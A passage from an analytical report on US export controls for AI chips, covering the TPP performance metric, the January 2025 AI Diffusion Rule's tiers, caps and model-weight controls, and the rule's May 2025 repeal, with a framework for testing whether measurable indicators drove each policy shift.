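# US AI chip export policy from the AI Diffusion Rule to the H200: what drove each shift

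## How US chip controls work and what would count as an indicator

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors that companies install in data centres to build and run AI models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading chips, and since October 2022 the US government has used that position to limit how much computing power China can buy. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the policy changed direction several times. Officials adopted a worldwide licensing system and dropped it before it applied. They stopped and then restarted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, launched a programme to export complete American AI systems, and agreed to let China buy a much stronger chip, the H200.

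Officials gave reasons for each policy change, and some cited things that can be measured, such as how good Chinese chips had become. Trade talks, revenue and lobbying may explain the decisions better. Distinguishing the stated reasons from these other motives takes some knowledge of how the controls work.

### What a licence is

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises it to keep a list of sensitive goods and require a licence to export them. To get a licence for a particular export, a company describes the goods, the buyer and the use, and BIS decides with other agencies whether to allow it. BIS also claims authority over many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters here because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips.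 Exporting without a licence can be a crime. In July 2025 the American software firm Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million in penalties over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

How hard it is to get an export licence depends on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to the product and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the exporter shows a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application with no starting presumption against it. For friendlier destinations there is also a presumption of approval. BIS can still approve individual applications under a presumption of denial, but the policy discourages companies from applying. *Revision to License Review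 Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026), which moved the H200 to case-by-case review, forecast 100 more applications a year because firms are more likely to apply under the softer policy. Under case-by-case review, officials can approve every application or leave them all undecided, so a change in review policy is weak evidence about how many chips will end up in China.

BIS can also move fast. The 2018 act exempts it from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments first, and its H200 rule took effect on the day of publication. It can also skip the rule and write to individual companies, as it did in May 2025 to tell makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for China. Because BIS does not have to defend a proposal in public, it leaves less of a public record of its reasons, which makes it harder to work out why a decision happened.

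### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed a licence requirement on sales to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. The control covered only chips that combined high processing power with a fast link to neighbouring chips, 600 gigabytes per second in the A100's case. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800; the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. A year later BIS tightened the rule, writing in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned that uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped link speed as a criterion and judged chips on processing power, with a second test to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. Licence applications for China and the other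 countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5) faced a presumption of denial. Within weeks Nvidia responded with the H20, which had far less processing power, to fit under the new limits, but kept very fast memory, which the limits did not cover. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, the company's flagship at the time.

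### Measuring a chip

The limits rest on a number called total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it in the control list, in text that it last corrected in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI computation consists mostly of such steps. The TPP formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets usually include that doubling, so TPP is usually the advertised number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length.

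The bit length is the number of bits that store each input. Chips calculate faster but less precisely with shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. A score of 4,800 is the main limit. BIS does not count the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, and if a chip supports several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest score.

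SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832, or 3.3 times the limit.

Performance density, the test added in 2023, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls in the most restricted category if its performance density is 5.92 or more, which at that TPP means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. Critics of H200 sales often describe that chip, which has the same TPP as the H100, as nine or almost ten times over the limit. That multiple is correct only if the limit is taken to be 1,600.

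| Chip | Maker | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second, approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia, for China | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 15,800 | 3.35 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| B300 (Blackwell generation) | Nvidia | 60,000 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 12,000 | 3.2 |

Some of these figures are calculated from others. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, notes that the H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but about 40% more memory bandwidth. It also says the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more bandwidth than the 910C, and the Huawei row is calculated from those ratios. The B300's TPP depends on the bit length used. At 8 bits, a Blackwell chip performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second,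 which gives a TPP of 40,000. At 4 bits, the B300 runs three times as fast, which gives 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, and BIS would use the higher number. As a check, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, also a think tank, puts the best American chips of late 2025 at about five times Huawei's best by TPP.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processors. It matters most when a company runs a finished model. To produce each word or fragment of a word, the chip must fetch the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, and it does relatively little arithmetic with each, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. During training, the chip works through many examples at once and uses each number it fetches in many calculations. Arithmetic speed then becomes the bottleneck, so TPP is the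 better guide, although training also needs decent bandwidth.

This is why the H20 was awkward for regulators. It is a poor chip for training because its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, but it is good for running models because its memory bandwidth is about 19% higher. BIS used both measures in its 2026 rule on the H200, which applies case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, and the B300 is above both.

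The table should be read with some caution because it shows theoretical peaks. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C delivers only about 60% of the H100's performance, less than the 75% or more expected from TPP alone. Buyers can also link weaker chips together in larger numbers. Khan and colleagues estimated that a Chinese lab could match a Blackwell training cluster with H200s for about 50% more money, assuming both ran at 8 bits. That is a far smaller handicap than the chips' TPPs of 15,800 and 60,000 would suggest. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a think tank more sympathetic to selling, also warns against reading too much into chip-to-chip comparisons.

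### Denial and diffusion

The case for denying China advanced chips rests on its shortage of computing power. McGuire argues that this is the one input where America is well ahead, and that China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Developers need ever more computing power, and Chinese factories make too few advanced chips to meet demand at home, so an imported Nvidia chip adds to China's total instead of replacing a Huawei chip. On this view, Washington should keep "as large of a lead as possible", in the words of the Council on Foreign Relations, because the most capable models may bring military advantages. BIS warned in 2023 that advanced models could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and speed up battlefield decisions. But controls also give Chinese firms a reason to develop replacements, and denial stops working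 once they succeed. Defenders reply that China has been trying to build a self-sufficient chip industry since at least 2014, well before the controls, and would carry on whatever Washington sold.

Supporters of diffusion argue that if Chinese and other foreign developers write their software for American chips, they will come to depend on those chips and keep buying them, and the revenue will pay for the next generation. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon 2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's hope that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about Huawei building digital infrastructure around the world and said, "We do not want the standard to become Chinese." ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reproduces a statement in which Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS,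 similarly defended the H200 decision as a way to strengthen the American technology ecosystem. ITIF adds that denying China chips may achieve less than its supporters think. It credits China with about a quarter of the world's data-centre computing capacity, against 44% for the United States, and describes some of China's capacity as surplus. Diffusion works only if the dependence lasts, and a government set on self-reliance can let its companies use Nvidia chips for now and still require them to buy Huawei's later.

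Both arguments depend on whether American chips displace Chinese ones or add to them. If Huawei could fill every order Nvidia loses, blocking sales would cost American firms money and slow China very little. But if Huawei can fill only a small share, selling gives China computing power it could not otherwise get. Huawei's output is therefore an obvious indicator, and people on both sides cited it. McGuire, who opposed the H200 sale, wrote that concern about competition from Huawei had partly driven the sale, then used production estimates to argue that the concern was mistaken.

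### Four questions for every decision

An indicator is a measurable fact, such as Huawei's yearly chip output, that could justify tightening or loosening the controls. A threshold is the value at which the policy is meant to change. The TPP limit of 4,800 is a threshold for chips. It determines which products need a licence, but gives officials no guidance on when circumstances in China or elsewhere have changed enough to justify a different policy. We ask the same four questions about each decision to find out whether anything did give them that guidance.

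1. Did officials name an indicator beforehand? After a decision it is easy to find a statistic that fits.
2. Did anyone measure it? Public estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ran from 200,000 to 400,000 chips, so whether the company had passed 300,000, say, would have depended on whose count officials used. Licensing data are patchy too: by September 2025 BIS had published none of its annual reports on trade with China since 2022.
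3. Had the indicator moved before the decision? If it stood still, it cannot explain why the policy changed when it did.
4. Would the opposite reading have changed the outcome? Nobody can rerun the decision, so the evidence here is indirect. It helps if officials said in advance what would change their minds. It counts against the indicator if they reversed themselves while the reading stayed the same, or asked for something unrelated in return.

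The October 2023 rule is an example of a fairly good result. The answer to the opening question is no, because BIS had not announced in 2022 that a particular measurement would trigger a revision, but the rule does better on the rest. Chip performance is measurable, Nvidia had released chips just outside the limits, and BIS cited their training ability as a reason for the change. If those chips had been useless for training, BIS would probably have had little reason to rewrite the limits in that way, though its concerns about smuggling and foreign subsidiaries might still have led to a new rule.

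A decision that fails the test can still be right, because a president may reasonably trade chips for something else the country needs. But failing would mean that the trade explains the decision.

### The decisions by date

- 7 October 2022: BIS introduces the controls on advanced AI chips for China.
- 25 October 2023: BIS publishes the expanded controls, based on TPP and performance density.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts all countries into three tiers (Bureau of Industry and Security (2025)).
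- April 2025: The US government blocks sales of the H20 to China.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it.
- July 2025: The administration signals that it will license the H20 after all.
- July 2025: The White House's AI Action Plan backs exports of the full American AI stack, from chips to applications.
- August 2025: Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales in China.
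- November 2025: President Trump declines to let China buy Blackwell chips.
- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that China may buy the H200, with a 25% fee for the US government (JD Supra).
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: BIS formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

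## The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Until then the chip controls had applied to China, the other countries under a US arms embargo and some others, including parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. Nvidia could sell as many H100s as it liked to a Polish or Malaysian company with no Chinese parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for every country, but eased the requirement for most buyers through exceptions, quotas and advance approval of trusted data-centre companies. BIS also controlled the weights of some AI models for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

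The rule took effect at once, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. The public could comment until the same day, and the Bureau of Industry and Security received 67 comments.

### Why BIS wanted worldwide controls

The 2022 and 2023 controls rested on the view that even a few advanced chips could help the Chinese military. For other countries, BIS worried about quantity, because training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. By limiting where large clusters of chips went, BIS hoped to influence where such models were developed and who could steal them. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025), a researcher at the policy research institute RAND, described computing power in this approach as a "strategic leverage point".

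BIS relied on two government assessments from 2024 for its view of the models' dangers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, judged that AI could support military applications, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. The Department of Homeland Security reached a similar view about weapons of mass destruction. BIS worried especially about model weights, because someone who steals them can instantly send copies anywhere and can more easily remove the model's safeguards.

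Both assessments concern what advanced AI could do in the wrong hands. BIS offered less evidence on whether chips were being diverted. It cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, but it did not estimate how many, which is the most obvious indicator for a policy against diversion.

BIS also had reasons to avoid an outright ban. It expected American developers to need large clusters abroad, and it thought foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss. Under the 2018 export control act, it had to protect US technological leadership. So it aimed for a staged release. The most advanced models and the largest clusters would stay in low-risk places while the government learned about each generation's risks, and other trade would continue "largely unimpeded". Anyone not subject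 to existing controls could still use American models over the internet.

### The three tiers

BIS sorted countries into three groups, which commentators call tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company from one of these places could buy any number of chips without a licence, provided they were for use within the top tier. It had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training a controlled model.

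The rule changed nothing for the bottom tier (Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5), where applications still faced a presumption of denial. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in this tier, along with countries not generally seen as AI rivals, such as Haiti and Zimbabwe.

All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, fell into the second tier. The rule put India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the same tier as Yemen.

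The rule's restrictions depended on where a buyer was headquartered as well as where it operated. A Chinese-owned company faced a presumption of denial anywhere in the world, and a Saudi-owned data centre in France could not use the exception that covered French-owned ones.

BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. A country's government had to have measures against diversion, and its firms had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. BIS published no scores, so an excluded government could not tell how far short it had fallen. Harithas, of the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal were left out of the top tier despite belonging to NATO. He suggests that Washington doubted their ability to enforce export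 controls. That may be right, but BIS did not give its reasons country by country.

### What a second-tier country could buy

For a second-tier country, BIS would apply a presumption of approval until the licensed chips reached a total of 790 million TPP. After that it would refuse. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have to wait until 2028 for more. Dividing the cap by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips:

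- H100: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900
- B200, an early Blackwell chip: 790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 21,900
- B300: 790,000,000 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 13,200

CSIS gives almost the same figures. It prices 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion and notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 of the weaker A100s.

Harithas treats the falling chip counts as a shrinking allowance. Using an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, he projects that the cap would allow about 6,400 chips of the 2027 generation. This is a little misleading because the cap is set in TPP, which measures computing power, and 21,900 B200s provide about as much computing power as 49,900 H100s.

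The cap does become more restrictive, but for two other reasons. Leading developers keep building bigger clusters, so a country with a fixed amount of computing power falls further behind them. BIS also counts the B300 against the cap at its 4-bit score of 60,000, so a country that used its whole cap on B300s but ran them at 8 bits would get about a third less computing power than from H100s.

Two provisions loosened the cap. A buyer outside the bottom tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, about 1,700 H100s or 450 B300s, and these purchases did not count towards the national total. The limit applied to a whole corporate group, so a company could not multiply it through subsidiaries. The seller also had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. But BIS relied on the buyer's own certificate, so separately owned front companies could each have claimed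 an allowance. BIS did require notice of shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, which would have given it some chance of spotting these companies.

The other provision let BIS raise a country's cap by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s, if its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips. The rule's list of such countries was empty on publication.

BIS also exempted some chips that it did not expect to end up in large clusters. Sellers could ship chips not designed or marketed for data centres, including powerful gaming cards, to the top two tiers without a licence. Private manufacturers could receive chips to develop, assemble or store, as long as they did not use them to train models.

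### Advance approval for data-centre companies

A national cap of 50,000 H100s is small for a large cloud company, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered to vet such companies once and then let them receive chips without a licence for each shipment. These chips did not count towards the host country's cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a hypothetical company, ABC, whose purchases draw on the national cap until it is approved and gets its own allowance.

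Companies from the top tier could apply to become universal validated end users. A single approval would let them build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier, but they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in second-tier countries, but at most 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full share. That company alone could have brought more chips into Malaysia than the country's cap allowed for everyone without advance approval combined. Because the limits were percentages of a company's total, a company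 that built more at home could also build more abroad.

Companies from the second tier could apply for national validated end-user status, one country at a time. Each approved company had a quota for each country where it was approved, which rose in steps from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.064 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). Several companies could hold quotas in the same country, so the national cap limited only buyers BIS had not vetted. A country with three approved companies could have had nearly a million H100s by 2027.

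The conditions required data centres to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for unclassified cloud services. BIS banned windows in the areas housing the servers and required either constant patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators had to vet staff for Chinese government ties and rid their supply chains of advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would prove that the chips had stayed in the country, for example by measuring how long a signal took to reach nearby secure servers.

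CSIS argues that these conditions favoured the American cloud companies, which already met many of them, over second-tier firms that had bought cheaper Chinese equipment. The second-tier firms also depended on their governments. Under one passage of the rule, US officials "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a company, while another makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. So a company in a country on poor terms with Washington could not have known whether it was worth applying.

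Even approved companies could not train the most advanced closed models in a second-tier country, or for a second-tier customer, without further permission.

### The control on model weights

BIS required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Applications to export weights to second-tier countries faced a presumption of denial. Companies from top-tier countries did not need a licence to export weights to their own facilities, including those in second-tier countries, if the facilities met the security rules. The requirement also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on American-designed chips.

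BIS explained how to count the operations. For each piece of training data, a simple model with N weights performs about 2N operations to produce an output and 4N to work out how to correct itself. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes:

Operations = 6 × N × D

A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion words or fragments of words, takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Developers also had to count some of the operations used by other models. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data and, if that model's weights were private, the operations used to train it. Otherwise a developer could have used most of the computation to train one model and then exported a smaller one trained on its output.

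BIS treated training computation as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26. Controls below that level would have achieved little, because closed models were already stored around the world and foreign developers had comparable ones. Government experts also agreed that models at that scale would make dangerous activities significantly easier. The availability of models below the threshold is a fact that others can check, but the experts' judgment is a forecast, and BIS did not publish the evidence for it.

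BIS excluded open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the control. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that, for the time being, their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. Private adaptations of these models were also excluded if the extra training was small. The limit was a quarter of the original training or a fixed number of operations, whichever was higher. The explanatory part of the rule gives the fixed number as 2 × 10^25, but the legal text gives 2.5 × 10^25.

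Finally, BIS made the threshold adjustable. It exempted closed models that fell behind the best open-weight model, since there would be no point in guarding a model worse than one anybody could download. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would provide opinions on where the line lay. This comparison is the closest thing in the rule to the kind of indicator described in the previous section, because BIS named it in advance, assigned agencies to measure it and fixed what would follow from a change.

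However, the legal text did not quite achieve this, because it compared training operations instead of the models' abilities. It exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model using the most efficient published methods. Suppose a Chinese lab published a model as good as any American one, and the most efficient published methods could reproduce it with 10^25 operations. The exemption would then cover closed models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, which the rule did not control anyway. A worse closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would still need a licence. The adjustment would have worked if open-weight developers caught up by using more chips, but not if they did so by using chips more efficiently.

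### Where the numbers came from

| Limit | Amount in H100s | Basis that BIS gave |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | "Well below" what the most advanced models need; no calculation |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | None for the amount |
| Country cap with government assurances | Up to 100,000 | None for the amount |
| Quota for a nationally approved company | 40,000 in early 2025, 320,000 in 2027 | A forecast of training clusters, less about 12 months |
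| Location limits of 50%, 25% and 7% | Depends on the company | None for the percentages |
| Closed model weights, 10^26 operations | Not applicable | Models already available below it; expert judgement about those above |

The origin of the quotas for nationally approved companies is the clearest. BIS wrote that it had studied how large a cluster developers would need for the most advanced models over the next three years, and had set the quotas "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind. It did not publish the study, but the quotas imply its estimates. The quota for the end of 2025 is about 100,000 H100s, so BIS must have put the leading cluster at about that size at the end of 2024. The quota for the end of 2026 implies an estimate of 270,000 H100s for the end of 2025.

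The forecast seems to end there. The 2027 quota is the same in all four quarters and only 19% higher than the previous quota, although BIS wrote elsewhere in the rule that developers increase their scale by several multiples each year. BIS may have left the later figures for the annual review it promised, or it may have stopped trusting its forecast.

Officials evidently chose the quotas as round numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP. Dividing each quota by 15,825, roughly the TPP of an H100, gives exactly 40,000, 60,000, 80,000, 100,000 and 120,000 chips, after which the quotas rise in steps of 50,000 to 320,000. The same division gives 1,700 chips for the small-order limit and almost 50,000 for the country cap. This is a sensible way to set a quota, but writing the figures as nine digits of TPP makes them look more exact than they are.

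The unexplained limits differ in how far they keep buyers from the 10^26-operation threshold. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years to complete 10^26 operations, so the small-order limit keeps buyers far from the frontier. But 50,000 H100s in one place would need only about two months, so the country cap could not have prevented a determined government from training a model at the threshold, at least if it gave all the chips to one company. BIS intended the cap to limit diversion and push companies towards advance approval, and a cap of 30,000 or 80,000 might have done that equally well. BIS also gave India and Yemen the same cap, although a country's diversion risk depends on its ports, companies and customs service.

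The percentages for cloud companies are even harder to explain. Using data from SemiAnalysis, CSIS found that more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in the top tier. The limits of 50% and 25% were therefore close to the existing distribution. BIS may have chosen them to preserve that distribution without forcing the largest companies to move anything, or it may have arrived at them by bargaining with the companies. The title of SemiAnalysis's own analysis includes the words "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears", which implies that some cloud companies fared much better under the limits than others.

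### The case against the rule, and the replies

Oracle, an American software and cloud company, was among the rule's most vocal opponents. Its executive vice president Ken Glueck published blog posts about it on 19 December, 5 January and 4 February, starting before the rule was released. The rule threatened Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia, which CSIS expected to exceed the 7% limit. A larger company could have made the same investment within the limit, which depends on how much computing power a company owns elsewhere.

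CSIS judged that Malaysia stood to lose more than any other country. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and nearly half of that was suitable for the latest Nvidia chips. Nvidia had a $4.3 billion partnership there with YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its server and cooling, the chips allowed under the country cap would have used about 70 megawatts, or 2% of the planned total. Most of the remaining capacity would have needed companies with advance approval, or customers who did not want advanced AI chips.

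Malaysia is also the best example of BIS's concern. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity there by 2027. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia does not have to smuggle them into China. The same figures support both sides of the debate, because the rule would have cost Malaysia a great deal of investment, partly because Chinese companies were behind much of the demand.

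Some second-tier countries would have gained from the rule. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the rule would have let them place small orders without one. The UAE had spent months negotiating over a partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and CSIS thought the country was well placed to win approval for its companies. A month before the rule came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), another think tank, had complained that Washington was concentrating on China and had barely begun to consider how much AI technology to share with ambitious partners such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS addressed that question in the rule, but it started both countries from the same cap as the rest of the second tier.

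The broader objection was that the United States would drive its partners away. Harithas feared that second-tier countries would slowly build a "Third Way", a set of mid-level AI technologies that were good enough for most purposes and did not depend on Washington. He did not expect many to turn straight to China, because Huawei was one to two generations behind in chip performance and manufacturing. Most second-tier countries had little chance of leading in AI, but he thought they would resent being forbidden to try. This is a prediction about politics over many years, and Harithas does not estimate how far resentment would push these countries away. But the rule did have a real weakness here, because BIS counted chips in detail and did not try to estimate how governments would react.

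A lab in those countries that had trained an advanced model on American chips could avoid the control on model weights by publishing them, because the control did not cover open-weight models. CSIS expected this exemption to encourage open-weight development, where Chinese companies were already strong.

A week after the rule appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *Silent Saboteurs*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group of five assumptions behind US AI policy, describes how Washington swung from "extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt" within those seven days. Rhodium considered R1 a feat of engineering that made it much easier for AI to spread around the world. If developers can make good models cheaply and give them away, controlling the largest clusters gives a government less control over AI than it thought.

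R1 weakened the case for the rule's control on model weights more than the case for its chip limits. BIS had justified the weight control partly by the lead of closed models over open ones. But a company still needs chips to run a model for millions of users, however cheaply someone else trained it, and CSIS argued that China remained short of the computing power to do so. BIS had also said that it could not stop the spread of models behind the frontier and was not trying to.

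Defenders also argued that the rule would affect few countries, because the United States and its closest allies already had most of the world's AI data centres. That was true of capacity in early 2025, but the argument overlooked countries that planned to expand, including India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. Defenders further argued that a few years of control would be worth a lot of ill will if AI that matches people across most kinds of work was only two or three years away, as some in Washington believed. Harithas accepted that logic but thought the rule was self-defeating if the aim was to keep the world on American technology for decades.

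The two sides disagreed mainly about how long the rule needed to remain effective. Someone who expected a decisive advance in AI by 2027 could accept caps that ran out that year, while anyone expecting a long commercial contest with China would worry more about where Malaysia bought its chips in 2035. BIS began counting licences against the caps in January and put the totals on a public dashboard, which it last updated on 10 February. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

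## The May 2025 repeal and the rule that replaced it in November 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would repeal it. Formal repeal required a new regulation, which BIS had not yet written, so Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS promised a replacement "in the future", which came eighteen months later. The announcement gave no timetable and did not describe the replacement's contents, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and issues guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025).

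### The guidance issued with the repeal

BIS published three guidance documents on the same day. They changed no regulation, but they told companies how BIS interpreted the existing ones.

One guidance document concerned Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS presumed that Huawei had used American software or equipment to produce them without the necessary licence. General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations forbids people to buy, use or service goods when they know that a violation has occurred, so a company in any country that ran Ascend chips might be breaking American law. BIS at first announced that using the chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon softened the announcement but left the guidance itself in place. The updated press release, which the law firm Akin Gump dates to 16 May in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues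 New Guidance* (2025), merely alerts industry to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips.

Another document, on American chips used to train Chinese AI models, emphasised the catch-all controls, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). These controls can require a licence for an otherwise permitted export if the seller knows about a forbidden use. A chip seller might need one if it knew that a foreign data centre would train a model for a Chinese company and that the model was meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Most commercial rentals were unaffected. For example, a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia to train a chatbot was unlikely to trigger the controls.

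The last document advised companies on how to spot customers who might divert chips to China. Together, the repeal and the guidance shifted work from governments to sellers. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) describes the result as more checks on customers and more freedom to work with countries that the Biden rule would have limited.

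### The reasons for dropping the rule

BIS said the Diffusion Rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". These complaints had some basis. Oracle had a large investment in Malaysia at stake, and governments including Poland's and India's disliked their place in the second tier. But BIS published no estimate of the cost to companies and named no country that had reduced its cooperation with Washington.

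The Biden administration had justified the rule on other grounds: advanced models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, thieves could copy model weights, and Chinese companies were obtaining chips through third countries. In May 2025, BIS did not say that any of this had changed or mention the two intelligence and homeland security assessments behind the original rule. It also did not discuss model weights, although it was about to stop enforcing the only control on them. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January might have supported an argument that controlling weights had become less useful, but BIS did not make it.

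BIS evidently still considered diversion a threat, since it issued guidance about it that day. So the two administrations agreed on at least one threat but disagreed about whether country caps were a sensible response.

Indicators don't explain the repeal well. BIS had not named any measurement that would lead it to drop the rule, and it cited none afterwards. The rule's costs to companies and its effect on allies were already visible in January, when Oracle and others were complaining. BIS acted before the comment period ended on 15 May. The obvious change between January and May was the change of president.

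### The options before the repeal

Five days before the announcement, Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) set out four ways the administration could replace the rule. It sorted them by how much weight each gave to controlling the technology, promoting American exports, and using chips as leverage over other governments. The Diffusion Rule had tried to do all three.

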